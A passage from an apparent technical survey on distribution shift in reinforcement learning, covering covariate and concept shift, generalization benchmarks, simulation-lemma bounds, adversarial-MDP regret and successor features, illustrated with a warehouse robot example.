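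Mesbah and Wu (2026) tested the effect of the inputs directly in *Before We Adapt*. They trained transition models in one room of a grid world, then froze them for testing. The agent could turn left, turn right or step forward, and the rules for these actions never changed. Some models received the agent's global coordinates and direction, while others received its direction and its distance to the nearest obstacle on each side. The tests included moving the whole room 26 or 39 cells along the grid without changing its layout, and changing the layout without moving the room.

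Moving the room did not change any distance reading, so the distance-based models faced no shift and their errors stayed fairly stable. The coordinates, however, fell outside the range seen in training. This is covariate shift without coverage, and the coordinate-based models became less accurate the further the room moved. When the layout changed, a step forward from a given cell could run into an obstacle that the coordinate-based models' inputs did not show, which is concept shift. Mesbah and Wu caution that the distance readings are an optimistic case, because they chose readings that are insensitive to movement of the room.

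Obstacles can move without causing any shift. Wibowo and colleagues count obstacles that move one cell at a time under a fixed rule as part of an unchanged environment, and count a switch to random or two-cell moves as a transition change. An agent that sees one still picture at a time may not be able to tell which way a forklift is travelling. If most forklifts used to drive north and most now drive south, what usually follows the same picture has changed, so the agent faces concept shift even though the forklifts obey the same rule. If the agent saw two pictures in a row, it could tell the direction, and the change would be covariate shift.

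With a partly visible map, the classification can change during an episode. *Memento 3* (2026) describes a game level in which fog covers everything outside the agent's immediate surroundings. An agent with memory can use its whole history h as the input, and the formula becomes

p(s' | h, a) = Σ_c p(c | h, a) p(s' | h, a, c)

Suppose the warehouse robot has no sign but makes several trips a day. On the first trip, its best guess about the doors depends on how common swapped entrances are that month. Once it has gone Left and arrived at shelf B, it knows the entrances are swapped, however common that is. A change in how often entrances are swapped is therefore concept shift on the first trip and covariate shift on the later ones.

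A camera change alters what the agent perceives but not the world itself. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021) show in *AdaRL* that the optimal policy, as a function of the underlying state, then stays the same. In their example, an agent balances a pole on a cart, and repainting the scene doesn't change how it should move the cart. But a policy that acts on images must infer the state from them, and new colours make the images unfamiliar, which is covariate shift.

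An image-based policy can undergo concept shift even when neither the transitions nor the rewards change. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left 70% of the time. Later it starts on the left only 30% of the time, and its camera shows everything mirrored. The image of the left side still appears 70% of the time, so the input distribution is the same. But if the agent has to walk to the middle, the correct response to that image changes from a step right to a step left.

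### Is the distinction only bookkeeping?

One objection to these cases is that the distinction depends only on how the problem is described. Adding a variable to the state can turn a change in transitions into a change in start states, and this method is not limited to maps. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026), for example, treats physical properties such as mass and friction as contexts, so a mismatch between training and deployment is a change in the context distribution p(c). If even the laws of physics were treated as starting conditions, no change would be described as concept shift.

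The objection is right about descriptions of the environment, but an agent's inputs depend on its sensors and memory, and adding a variable to the equations does not give the agent access to it. For example, if the entrances are swapped on half of all days, a robot without a sign or memory earns 7.2 on average whichever door it chooses, while one with a sign can earn 9. More training data cannot help the first robot close this gap, because it receives the same input on both kinds of day.

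*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses a related criterion. It treats two environments as different only if some way of acting would produce different observations or feedback in them. Two programs with different code and hidden states can therefore be the same environment for the agent. The paper also separates new goals under fixed rules from new rules, because only new rules change how the environment responds to the agent.

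The choice of inputs determines which kind of shift the agent faces, but doesn't guarantee that the agent can handle it. An observable context helps only if training covered enough of its values. Hallak and colleagues argued against including a fixed context in the state for a related reason. No action leads from a state with one map to a state with another, so the enlarged problem splits into unconnected parts. An agent that stores a separate value for each state therefore learns nothing about one map from its experience on another. A neural network can do better, but only if it learns what the maps have in common.

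If the sign always showed the original arrangement during training, the robot did not need to learn to read it. Agents trained on the Procgen game CoinRun with the coin always in the same place had a similar problem when the coin moved. Even varied training can miss some combinations of inputs. Suppose the robot trained on only the first three cases in the table above. The rule "go Right if either the sign or the price is unusual" fits all three. In the fourth case, where both are unusual, the rule sends the robot to shelf A for a value of 9 instead of shelf B for 18.

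*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) shows that limited training can in effect turn a visible context into a hidden one. In its example, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can follow a hand-drawn map, which always marks the right enclosure, or look through the windows, which works 95% of the time. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so ordinary reinforcement learning teaches it to rely on the map. If it then misreads more than 5% of new maps, looking through the windows would have been better. The map contains all the information the robot needs, but the robot has trained in too few zoos to read new maps reliably.

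Ghosh and colleagues model this as a problem with a hidden context. At the start of each episode, one of the environments consistent with the training data is drawn at random, and the agent doesn't know which. They prove that, if the assumed prior over environments is right, a policy's expected return in this problem equals its expected return at test time.

In another experiment, an agent had to guess what a picture of clothing showed until it got the answer right, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong guess. An agent trained with a standard method learned to give one fixed answer per picture, so on new pictures it often repeated the same wrong answer. An agent that tried its next most likely answer after each wrong guess did equally well in training and better on new pictures. An agent that may misread its inputs therefore benefits from checking the results of its actions, even when the inputs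 contain all the information it needs.

### Generalization across levels and contexts

Much of the earlier evidence comes from the 2020 benchmark Procgen. In the standard test, an agent trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps and is then scored by its return on the full range of levels. Researchers often report the generalization gap, the return on training levels minus the return on test levels. According to the survey, a small gap doesn't imply good performance, since an agent that acts at random has a gap of about zero.

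Keshari (2026) followed up this problem in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* by comparing trained agents with random play on the same levels. The agents used PPO, a common learning algorithm, and trained for 8 million steps on 200 levels of each of eight games. On unseen levels, they clearly beat random play in five games. In Heist, they scored 2.88 against 3.15 for random play. Training for 25 million steps raised the Heist score on the training levels to 6.94, well above random play, but did not improve the score on unseen levels. The rules were the same in all levels, so the agents failed to generalize rather than having learned something that was no longer true.

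The results also depended on how agents chose actions from their learned policies. In the game Miner, agents that sampled actions from their learned probabilities scored 5.93 on unseen levels, about five times the score of random play. The same agents scored 0.60, below random play, when they always took the most probable action. The short training budget limits what these figures show about stronger agents. Without the random-play baseline, the gap between scores on training and unseen levels would not have distinguished a failure to learn from a failure to generalize.

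The choice of training levels matters as well as their number. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) tested agents on hand-made levels of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Agents trained on random levels never solved the first level, while agents trained with either of two methods that chose levels based on the agent's progress always solved it. On a harder level, one of these methods succeeded 83% of the time, and training on random levels again never succeeded. On at least one level, every method failed.

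Experiments with language models support the same conclusion. *RLVE* (2025) trained models on growing collections of environments that generate automatically checkable problems, and tested them on 50 kinds of problem not used in training. Larger collections consistently helped. More data alone was not enough, since even one environment can generate unlimited problems. *Agent-World* (2026) trained models to use software tools and increased the number of training environments from zero to 1,978. The average score on four tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller gains after the first 500 environments.

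In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 17 methods designed for robustness under 273 settings that disturbed observations, actions, dynamics or other parts of the task. On average, these methods did better than standard ones, but both groups performed much worse as the disturbances grew. The type of shift a method targeted did not reliably predict where it worked best.

An agent can sometimes infer a hidden context from experience without further training. In *Scaling to Adapt*, Yan, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this in a grid world where hidden rules changed what the movement commands did. They trained a model on one rule at a time, then froze its weights and tested it on new pairs of rules. Without any examples from the new environment, the model predicted the next state correctly 31.6% of the time. With 256 observed steps, each showing the picture before, the action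 and the picture after, its accuracy rose to 69.3%.

A further experiment varied where the examples came from.

| Examples given to the model | Correct predictions | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8% | 7.7% |
| Right rules, same layout | 69.1% | 42.3% |
| Right rules, different layout | 69.1% | 40.8% |
| Wrong rules, same layout | 22.0% | 2.4% |

Examples from another layout helped almost as much as examples from the same one, while examples with the wrong rules were worse than none, so the model was using the examples to infer the hidden rules rather than to memorize the surroundings. The examples became part of the input and made much of the hidden context visible. More training improved this ability to infer rules overall, but the largest models reached fewer goals than some smaller ones.

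In the unfamiliar puzzle games of *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the agent receives no instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal by playing. *Schema* (2026) has language models build and check programs that describe each game, and concludes that frontier models have the ability to understand such environments.

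## How much return each kind of change can cost

The kind of shift alone doesn't determine how much return an agent will lose. If the agent keeps its old policy, a standard result called the simulation lemma puts an upper limit on the loss. This limit rises much faster with changes in transitions than with changes in rewards, but changed transitions are more dangerous than changed rewards only under some conditions.

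### The simulation lemma

Take two MDPs with the same states, actions and discount factor, such as a warehouse before and after a change, and run the same policy in both. Scale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so that no return exceeds 1/(1 − γ). Two numbers measure how far apart the MDPs are:

- ε_R is the largest difference in the average reward for one step, over all states and policies.
- ε_T is the largest difference between the distributions of the next state, found by adding up the absolute differences in probability. If 1% of the probability moves from one next state to another, the first loses 0.01 and the second gains 0.01, so ε_T is 0.02. It cannot exceed 2.

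Write V for the policy's value in one MDP and V̂ for its value in the other. The simulation lemma is

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γ ε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, reproduce a short proof. Let r(s) be the average reward in state s under the policy and P(s' | s) the probability of moving to s'. By the Bellman equations, the difference in value splits into three parts:

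V(s) − V̂(s) = [r(s) − r̂(s)] + γ Σ_s' [P(s' | s) − P̂(s' | s)] V(s') + γ Σ_s' P̂(s' | s) [V(s') − V̂(s')]

The difference in rewards is at most ε_R. The sum containing P − P̂ moves at most ε_T/2 of the probability, in the worst case from a state worth 1/(1 − γ) to one worth nothing, so it is at most γ ε_T/(2(1 − γ)). The last sum is at most γΔ, where Δ is the largest difference in value in any state. Together these give

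Δ ≤ ε_R + γ ε_T/(2(1 − γ)) + γΔ

Moving γΔ to the left and dividing by 1 − γ gives the lemma.

The quantity 1/(1 − γ), often called the horizon, is roughly the number of steps that matter for the agent's return. A reward error lowers the return by at most ε_R per step, so the maximum total loss is proportional to the horizon. A transition error can put the agent in the wrong state and make it lose all the reward it would have received from then on, a loss that can itself be proportional to the horizon. Because this can happen at every step, the maximum total loss from transition errors is proportional to the horizon squared.

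With γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. If ε_R = 0.01 and the transitions stay the same, the policy's return changes by at most 1. If ε_T = 0.01 and the rewards stay the same, it changes by at most 49.5.

The lemma uses average rewards, so a change in transitions alone can contribute to both terms. The wet floor described earlier, which cut the success rate of a step from 90% to 50%, makes ε_T at least 0.8 and ε_R at least 0.4.

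### A tighter bound

The figure of 49.5 is too high because the proof above adds ε_T/2 at every step to the probability that the change has altered the agent's path, without excluding cases where the path has already been altered. In the example, this probability reaches 200 × 0.005 = 1 after 200 steps, which would mean the agent has no chance of being where it would have been without the change.

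Lobel and Parr instead track how much probability the two MDPs still have in common. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of it, so at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t remains after t steps. After 200 steps that is 37%. On the common part, the rewards differ by at most ε_R, and on the rest they differ by at most 1. The expected rewards at step t therefore differ by at most

1 − (1 − ε_R)(1 − ε_T/2)^t

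Multiplying by γ^t and adding up over all steps gives

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

For ε_T = 0.01 alone, the bound falls from 49.5 to about 33.1, while the bound for ε_R = 0.01 alone stays at 1. The older formula is a linear approximation of the new one for small errors, and it quickly becomes inaccurate as ε_T grows. At ε_T = 0.03, the older formula gives a bound of 148.5, which exceeds the maximum possible loss of 100, while the new formula gives 59.8.

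No formula that uses only γ, ε_R and ε_T can improve on this bound, because Lobel and Parr give an example that reaches it exactly. In the first MDP, a good state gives a reward of 1 per step, a bad state gives 0, and the agent stays forever in whichever state it starts in. In the second, the good state gives a reward of 1 − ε_R, and at each step the agent moves from it to the bad state with probability ε_T/2. An agent that starts in the good state has an expected return of 1/(1 − γ) in the first MDP and (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)) in the second.

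With ε_R = 0 and ε_T = 0.01, its return falls from 100 to 66.9. Lobel and Parr observe that the transition error acts like heavier discounting. A discount factor of 0.99 is equivalent to a 1% chance of the episode ending after each step, and the risk of falling raises that chance to about 1.5%.

### Whether transition changes really cost more

Comparing 33.1 with 1 is misleading because ε_R is a share of the largest reward and ε_T is an amount of probability, so an error of 0.01 in one isn't equivalent to an error of 0.01 in the other. In the example, a reward error of about 0.33 has the same bound as a transition error of 0.01.

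A new objective can easily change rewards by that much. If a state's reward drops from 1 to 0, then ε_R = 1 and the bound is 100, however the transitions change. The most extreme transition change, ε_T = 2, is about as bad as this extreme reward change. Its bound is 99, because the agent still collects its first reward before its first transition.

The horizon matters too. For equal values of ε_R and ε_T, the transition term of the simulation lemma is larger only if γ is above 2/3. Lobel and Parr also give the older bound for episodes of H steps without discounting:

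ε_R H + ε_T H(H − 1)/4

With both errors at 0.01, the two terms are equal at 5 steps. At 100 steps they are 1 and 24.75.

The worst case also depends on the agent never recovering. If the bad state in the two-state example led straight back to the good one, the agent would earn about 99.5 instead of 66.9, with the same 0.5% chance of falling at each step. The transition error would be the same size, but the agent would lose one step's reward per fall rather than all future rewards. In a building, a door that locks behind the robot can therefore reduce its return far more than a detour does, even if both changes have the same ε_T.

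The lemma also measures how much a fixed policy's return changes, not how much the agent loses by keeping that policy instead of a better one. The warehouse robot that always goes Left shows the difference.

| | Entrances swapped | Shelf B pays 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Return of always going Left before the change | 9 | 9 |
| Return of always going Left after the change | 5.4 | 9 |
| Best possible return after the change | 9 | 18 |
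| Loss from keeping the old policy | 3.6 | 9 |

The reward change doesn't affect the robot's return, because the robot never visits shelf B. But it leaves the robot further below the best return now possible than the transition change does.

Lobel and Parr show that this second kind of loss is at most twice the bound for a fixed policy. Let π_old be the best policy before the change and π_new the best one after it. We can get from the return of π_new in the new environment to that of π_old in three steps. The first evaluates π_new in the old environment, the second replaces it with π_old there, and the third evaluates π_old in the new environment. The second step cannot lower the return, because π_old is the best policy in the old environment. The other two each lower it by at most the fixed-policy bound. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 2 for ε_R = 0.01 and about 66 for ε_T = 0.01.

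### When small errors stay small

ε_T does not depend on how far apart the outcomes are. If a robot's movements are deterministic, stopping a centimetre short of the expected position gives an ε_T of 2, the same as ending up in another building. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, posted May 2026) gives a bound that uses distances instead. The paper is about errors in the model of the environment that an agent learns inside, but the bound applies to any two deterministic environments with the same states and actions.

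Let ε_dyn be the largest distance between the next states in the two environments, and ε_rew the largest difference in reward. The bound also uses Lipschitz constants. A function's Lipschitz constant limits how much it can magnify a difference between two inputs. With constants L_f for the transitions, L_r for the rewards and L_π for the policy, the returns differ by at most

ε_rew/(1 − γ) + ε_dyn × γ L_r(1 + L_π)/[(1 − γ)(1 − γK)], where K = L_f(1 + L_π)

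The constant K bounds how much of an existing error carries over to the next step. If the agent is a distance e from where it would have been, its action can differ by up to L_π e and its next position by up to K e, plus at most ε_dyn from the new transition error. If K is 0.5, old errors at least halve at every step and the total never exceeds 2ε_dyn, but if K is 1, the total can grow by up to ε_dyn at every step.

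With γ = 0.99 and L_r(1 + L_π) = 1, the reward error is multiplied by 100 whatever the value of K. The transition error is multiplied by about 196 when K = 0.5 and by 9,900 when K = 1. The second horizon factor appears at K = 1 because the environment preserves errors, and largely disappears at K = 0.5 because errors fade.

The bound requires γK to be less than 1, so for γ = 0.99, K must be less than about 1.01. Timor and colleagues leave open the case where errors grow faster. This restriction is serious, partly because the formula does not account for a policy's ability to correct errors. A driver who steers back towards the middle of the lane reduces an error, but the term L_π enters the formula as if every reaction could increase the error.

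Timor and colleagues tested the bound on 525 combinations of an environment, a policy and a slightly wrong model, 150 of them synthetic and 375 from a standard family of control problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. The bound held every time, but the median ratio of the bound to the actual difference in return was about 65. It was about 29 for the control problems and 286 for the synthetic ones. In each group, at least one case came within about 0.1% of the bound. A large bound is therefore a poor predictor of the actual loss, even though the bound is nearly tight in the worst case.

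Transition errors can also take more data to remove than reward errors. In a synthetic control task, Timor and colleagues trained separate models of the rewards and the transitions. Ten times as much data reduced the reward model's error by a factor of about 9, but the transition model's by only about 1.3. This may be because the reward was a single number, while the next state had many components. These factors would differ in other environments, and a reward that depends on human judgement could be much harder to learn.

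### Reward changes that leave the best policy intact

The size of a reward change can be as misleading about lost return as the size of a transition change. Random reward errors that average to zero don't alter any policy's expected return. Timor and colleagues show that with REINFORCE, a basic learning algorithm, such noise makes individual updates less accurate but leaves them correct on average. More trials reduce this inaccuracy, but they cannot remove a systematic error that favours some policies over others.

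Some systematic changes are harmless too. In potential-based reward shaping, a designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward to

R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The agent receives the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays back the potential of the state it leaves. Over an episode that visits s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the extra rewards add up to

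[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Every term cancels except −Φ(s₀), as long as the end of the episode has a potential of zero. The same holds in endless problems if the potentials are bounded. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount:

Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The ranking of the actions and the optimal policy stay the same. Designers use shaping to reward progress during long tasks whose real reward comes only at the end.

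Suppose the designer assigns shelf B a potential of 20 and everything else a potential of zero. The reward for arriving at shelf B is now 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the reward for picking up the item there is 6 − 20 = −14. The value of going Right is 18 + 0.9 × (−14) = 5.4, as before, so Left is still better. The rewards have changed by up to 20, twice the largest original reward, but a robot that follows the old policy loses no return. If the designer had added the bonus of 18 without the later deduction, Right would be worth 23.4 and would become the best action.

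Shaping is concept shift for a reward model and makes its old predictions for shelf B badly wrong, but it doesn't change the optimal policy.

The cancellation doesn't depend on the transitions, so shaping remains harmless on any map. A transition change can also be harmless, but usually only for particular rewards. For example, swapping the entrances does no harm when both shelves give the same reward.

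### Rewards that change every episode

In the cases above, the environment changes once and the policy stays fixed. A learner may instead face new rewards or transitions in every episode and adjust its policy as it goes. Theorists usually measure its losses by regret, the difference between what the best single policy would have earned over all episodes and what the learner earned:

Regret = max_π Σ_t V_t^π − Σ_t V_t^(π_t)

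Here V_t^π is the expected return of policy π in episode t, and π_t is the policy the learner used in that episode. If always going Left would have returned 700 over 100 days, always going Right would have returned 500, and the learner's return was 650, its regret is 700 − 650 = 50.

Theorists imagine an adversary that knows the learner's algorithm and chooses all the changes in advance, so that their results cover every possible pattern of change. The main concern is how regret grows with the number of episodes, T. Growth slower than T is called sublinear. If regret grows as √T, for example, four times as many episodes double the total and halve the average per episode, so the learner eventually does almost as well as the best fixed policy. If regret grows in proportion to T, the learner may keep losing the same amount in every episode.

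A change can greatly reduce return even when regret is low. Suppose shelf A gives a reward of 9 on even days and nothing on odd days, and shelf B does the opposite. Always choosing the same shelf earns an average of 4.5 per day. A robot that also earns 4.5 has no regret relative to the best fixed choice, but one that knew the pattern would earn 9.

When transitions are fixed, a learner can cope with arbitrary reward changes because each policy's occupancy stays the same from one episode to the next. A policy's total return so far is its occupancy multiplied by the sum of the rewards. The learner can add up the rewards, estimate how each policy would have done, and gradually shift towards the better ones.

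It can do this even if it sees only the rewards along its own path, a condition called bandit feedback, and doesn't know the transitions at the start. Li and Tsuchiya (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Adversarial MDPs with Unknown Transitions*, gave the first algorithm for this setting with the best possible growth rate, in November 2026. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, its regret grows as

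H√(SAT)

apart from logarithmic factors. Earlier algorithms had an extra factor of √S or H^(3/2). The full guarantee also contains a term that doesn't grow with T but includes high powers of S and A, so the rate describes very long runs. Still, every factor is polynomial, and doubling the length of an episode doesn't square the difficulty of the problem.

### Transitions that change every episode

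The same approach fails when the transitions change, because a policy no longer has a fixed occupancy. Averaging the transitions doesn't help. If two doors in a row are both open on half of all days and both closed on the others, a robot can get past both on 50% of days. In the average transition function, each door is open half the time regardless of the other, so the robot would get past both on only 25% of days. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, identify this mismatch as the reason earlier methods, which estimated an average transition function, could not guarantee sublinear regret.

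The deeper difficulty comes from a problem called the combination lock. Tian, Wang and colleagues adapted it to changing transitions in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (2020), which studies games where a player cannot see the opponents' moves. To such a player, an opponent's new strategy looks like a change in the transitions. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour give a simpler version in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026).

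In one example, a building has H steps, each with a red room and a blue room, and every room has two buttons. At each step, one room is on the right track and the other is a dead end. On the right track, the correct button leads to the next room on the track, and the wrong button leads to a dead end. In a dead end, both buttons lead to another dead end. The sequence of correct buttons never changes, but every night a separate coin toss for each step decides which colour is on the right track.

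The same policy, pressing the correct sequence of buttons, is best every night, but the learner cannot find that sequence one button at a time. Whether a button is right or wrong, the learner goes on through red and blue rooms in a random order. The only useful signal is the reward at the end, which is slightly more likely if every button was right. The learner is in effect choosing among 2^H separate codes, and it learns almost nothing about the others from trying one.

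The regret follows from the number of codes. In T episodes, the learner can try each code about T/2^H times. Since the rewards are random, that many trials can reveal a difference in average reward of about √(2^H/T), but nothing much smaller. If the correct code is better by just that amount, the learner misses out on it in most episodes, and its total regret is about

T × √(2^H/T) = √(2^H T)

With fewer than about 2^H episodes, the learner cannot try every code, and its regret grows in proportion to T. For a lock with 20 steps, 2^H is about a million.

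If the colours stayed the same every night, the building would have only 80 combinations of room and button, and the learner could try them all and draw a map. Because the colours change each night, the problem grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

The final reward in this lock follows the changing colours, so the rewards change along with the transitions, but the changing rewards aren't what makes the problem hard. Schlisselberg and colleagues show that the lost return stays exponential, with H − 1 in place of H, even if the learner sees the full reward function after every episode. Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for rewards that never change.

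The problem is hard because the learner cannot see the transitions. If it received a list each morning of where every button had led the night before, it would know the whole code after one night. Schlisselberg and colleagues prove more generally that when the learner sees the full transition function after each episode, its regret has only polynomial factors, even if it still sees only the rewards on its own path. The exponential factor in the regret therefore comes from a hidden context, like the unmarked warehouse entrances, rather than from the changes in transitions themselves.

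Seeing the transitions gives the learner enough information, but learning can still take too much computing time. Schlisselberg and colleagues credit a 2013 conference paper by Abbasi-Yadkori and others with showing that sublinear regret is still computationally hard to achieve in general. An online version, Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Szepesvári (2013), *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions*, has a more positive result for environments where the agent's starting position soon stops mattering, whichever transitions the adversary picks. In these environments, a learner that sees each episode's transitions and rewards afterwards has regret that grows as √T, and the method is efficient when it has only a modest number of policies to compare. The result doesn't cover the combination lock, where one wrong button affects the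 rest of the episode. As in the two-state example, transition changes reduce return most when the agent cannot recover.

### Impossible or only exponential?

Some papers describe learning under adversarial transitions as impossible. *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (Jin, Rouyer and colleagues, 2023) does so in its abstract, but its introduction adds that this is impossible "without paying exponential dependence on the episode length". This agrees with Tian and colleagues' lower bound on regret, which is the smaller of √(2^H T) and T, up to a constant. The bound allows sublinear regret only after a number of episodes that is exponential in the episode length.

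Algorithms from 2026 reach sublinear regret with this exponential dependence. The table compares their rates with those for easier cases, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. In the top row, S is the total number of states, and in the other rows it is the number of states possible at each step.

| What changes | What the learner sees after each episode | What the best fixed policy may use | Regret |
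|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Its own path and rewards | Current state | H√(SAT) |
| Rewards and transitions | All rewards and transitions | Current state | √(H³ST) |
| Rewards and transitions | Its own path and rewards | Current state | √(A^H ST) |
| Rewards and transitions | Its own path and rewards | Everything so far in the episode | √((SA)^H T) |

Schlisselberg and colleagues completed the proofs for the two middle rows, and Wang and colleagues proved the rate in the bottom row. In each of these three rows, no algorithm can do better by more than the omitted factors.

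The last two rows differ because they compare the learner with different policies. In a fixed MDP, an optimal policy needs only the current state, but that is no longer true when the transitions vary. If a sign at the warehouse gate shows the day's arrangement, a robot that remembers the sign when it reaches the junction can do better than one that sees only the junction. Wang and colleagues give an example with five episodes in which the best policy without memory has an average loss of 2/5 and the best policy with memory has none. Matching the best policy with memory takes longer. With 20 steps, two states per step and two actions, A^H is about a million and (SA)^H is about a trillion.

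These guarantees hold against an adversary that can change every step of every episode, and most real environments are less adversarial. If the transitions usually stay close to a common pattern, the algorithm of Jin and colleagues has regret of about √T + C, ignoring other factors. C is the sum, over all episodes and steps, of the largest distance between the actual transitions and that pattern, measured as for ε_T. If the warehouse entrances are swapped on 50 days out of 10,000, each of those days adds 2, so C is 100, the same as √T. If they are swapped on half of all days, C is 10,000 and the bound is too large to be useful.

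Yet that second case isn't a hard problem, since the robot only has to learn which of two doors pays better on average. Schlisselberg and colleagues cover it by assuming that the adversary controls the transitions at only Λ fixed steps of each episode. When those steps are consecutive and the learner knows which they are, regret against the best policy without memory grows as

H√(S³ A^(Λ+1) T)

The exponent now depends on the number of vulnerable steps instead of the length of the episode. The warehouse has one such step, the junction, so A^(Λ+1) is 4 however long the corridors are. If the learner doesn't know which steps are vulnerable, the method still works, but its regret grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T.

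## Adapting to a new reward when the transitions stay the same

When only the reward changes, what an agent has learned about where its actions lead is still correct. How quickly it can adapt to the new reward depends on how it stored that knowledge.

A model-free agent stores only action values, which for the warehouse robot are 9 for Left and 5.4 for Right. The value of Right combines the route to shelf B with the reward there, so when the reward rises from 6 to 20, the robot has to drive Right and collect it, perhaps several times, before the stored value is correct. A model-based agent stores the transitions and rewards separately. It can replace the 6 with a 20 and plan again, but planning takes computation at every decision. The successor representation, which Dayan introduced in 1993, is a compromise between the two. It stores the expected number of visits to each state, which the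 agent can combine with any rewards to compute action values.

### Values as visits multiplied by rewards

Write V for the column of state values under a policy π and r for the column of average immediate rewards in each state. In this notation, the Bellman equations are

V = r + γP^π V

Solving for V, in the same way as for the occupancy, gives

V = Mr, where M = (I − γP^π)^(-1) = I + γP^π + γ²(P^π)² + …

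The entry of M in row s and column s' is the expected discounted number of visits to s' when the agent starts in s and follows π. *Reward Bases* reaches the same formula by adding up the rewards expected now, after one step, after two steps and so on. The occupancy is d = (1 − γ)μM.

The agent can learn M without receiving any rewards. After a step from s to s', it updates row s by

M(s, ·) ← M(s, ·) + α[1_s + γM(s', ·) − M(s, ·)]

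where α is the learning rate and 1_s is a row with a 1 for state s and zeros elsewhere. This is the usual rule for learning values, with visits in place of rewards.

To choose between actions, the robot needs a separate row for each action. At the junction, these rows are:

| First action | Visits to the junction | Visits to shelf A | Visits to shelf B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Right | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

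With rewards of 0 at the junction, 10 at shelf A and 6 at shelf B, the table gives 9 for Left and 5.4 for Right. Once the robot learns that the reward at shelf B is now 20, the same table gives 0.9 × 20 = 18 for Right, without another trip. But a robot that always turns Left never visits shelf B, so it has to explore or be told the new reward.

If someone swaps the entrances instead, the table still gives 9 for Left and 5.4 for Right, although Left is now worth 5.4 and Right 9. Knowing every reward doesn't correct these values, because the table's predicted visits are wrong.

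*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) connects this difference to the psychologist Edward Tolman's experiments with rats. In latent learning, an animal explores a maze and later discovers food in a particular place. In a detour task, a barrier blocks its usual route. A successor table can handle the new food, but it generally can't handle the barrier until the agent has travelled the changed routes from the starting point.

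### Why the table can miss the best policy

M describes visits under the old policy, so multiplying it by the new rewards r gives the value of that policy under those rewards. Choosing the action with the highest value in each state gives a new policy that is at least as good as the old one but may be far from the best.

Suppose the robot starts at a gate. A corridor leads to the junction, and a side door leads to a loading bay, where picking up an item gives a reward of 10. Under the original rewards, the side door is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the corridor is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the robot uses the side door. If it reached the junction, it would turn Left, so its table lists 0.81 expected visits to shelf A and none to shelf B for the corridor.

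When shelf B's price rises to 20, the table still gives the corridor a value of 8.1, so the robot keeps using the side door. Yet taking the corridor and turning Right is worth 0.81 × 20 = 16.2. The table gives the correct value of 18 for turning Right at the junction, but the corridor's value is still based on turning Left there. A model-based robot would find the better route by planning, with no new experience except the price.

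### Successor features and a library of policies

A table with a column for every state is impractical in large environments. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replace states with features. They write the reward as a weighted sum

R(s, a, s') = φ(s, a, s') · w

where φ is a list of features of a step and w is a list of weights. In the warehouse, the features could count pick-ups at shelf A, shelf B and the loading bay, with prices as weights. The successor features ψ^π(s, a) are the expected discounted totals of φ when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π. Since the weights are the same at every step, they come out of the sum:

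Q^π(s, a) = ψ^π(s, a) · w

A price change is therefore concept shift for the reward weights w, but the successor features ψ of each old policy remain correct. Estimating the new w is ordinary supervised learning, and in the warehouse three noise-free rewards are enough to determine it. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a producer with a fairly stable production line but varying prices.

The values still belong to particular policies. To choose well among several of them, Barreto and colleagues use generalized policy improvement. The agent keeps successor features for policies π₁ to π_n, evaluates all of them under the new weights, and takes the action

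argmax_a max_i Q^(π_i)(s, a)

In each state, generalized policy improvement picks the action with the highest estimated return under the new reward, assuming the agent then follows whichever old policy does best after that action. The agent chooses again in the same way in the next state, and switching to a better continuation never lowers the return. If the value estimates are exact, the resulting policy is therefore at least as good as every old policy from every state.

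The combined method can also do better than every old policy. Suppose the robot learned a second policy while shelf A was empty. This policy also uses the side door, but it would turn Right at the junction. Its successor features predict 0.81 visits to shelf B if the robot takes the corridor. When shelf B's price rises to 20, both old policies still earn 9 because they use the side door. The combined method values the corridor at 16.2, so it takes the corridor and then turns Right. This assumes the robot learned the corridor's successor features through exploration, since neither old policy uses the corridor.

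If the estimated values are off by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and errors of up to 0.1, the new policy's value might be up to 2 lower than that of the best old policy. The guarantee is also only relative to the agent's old policies. If none of them would turn Right at the junction, the robot may still miss the route to shelf B.

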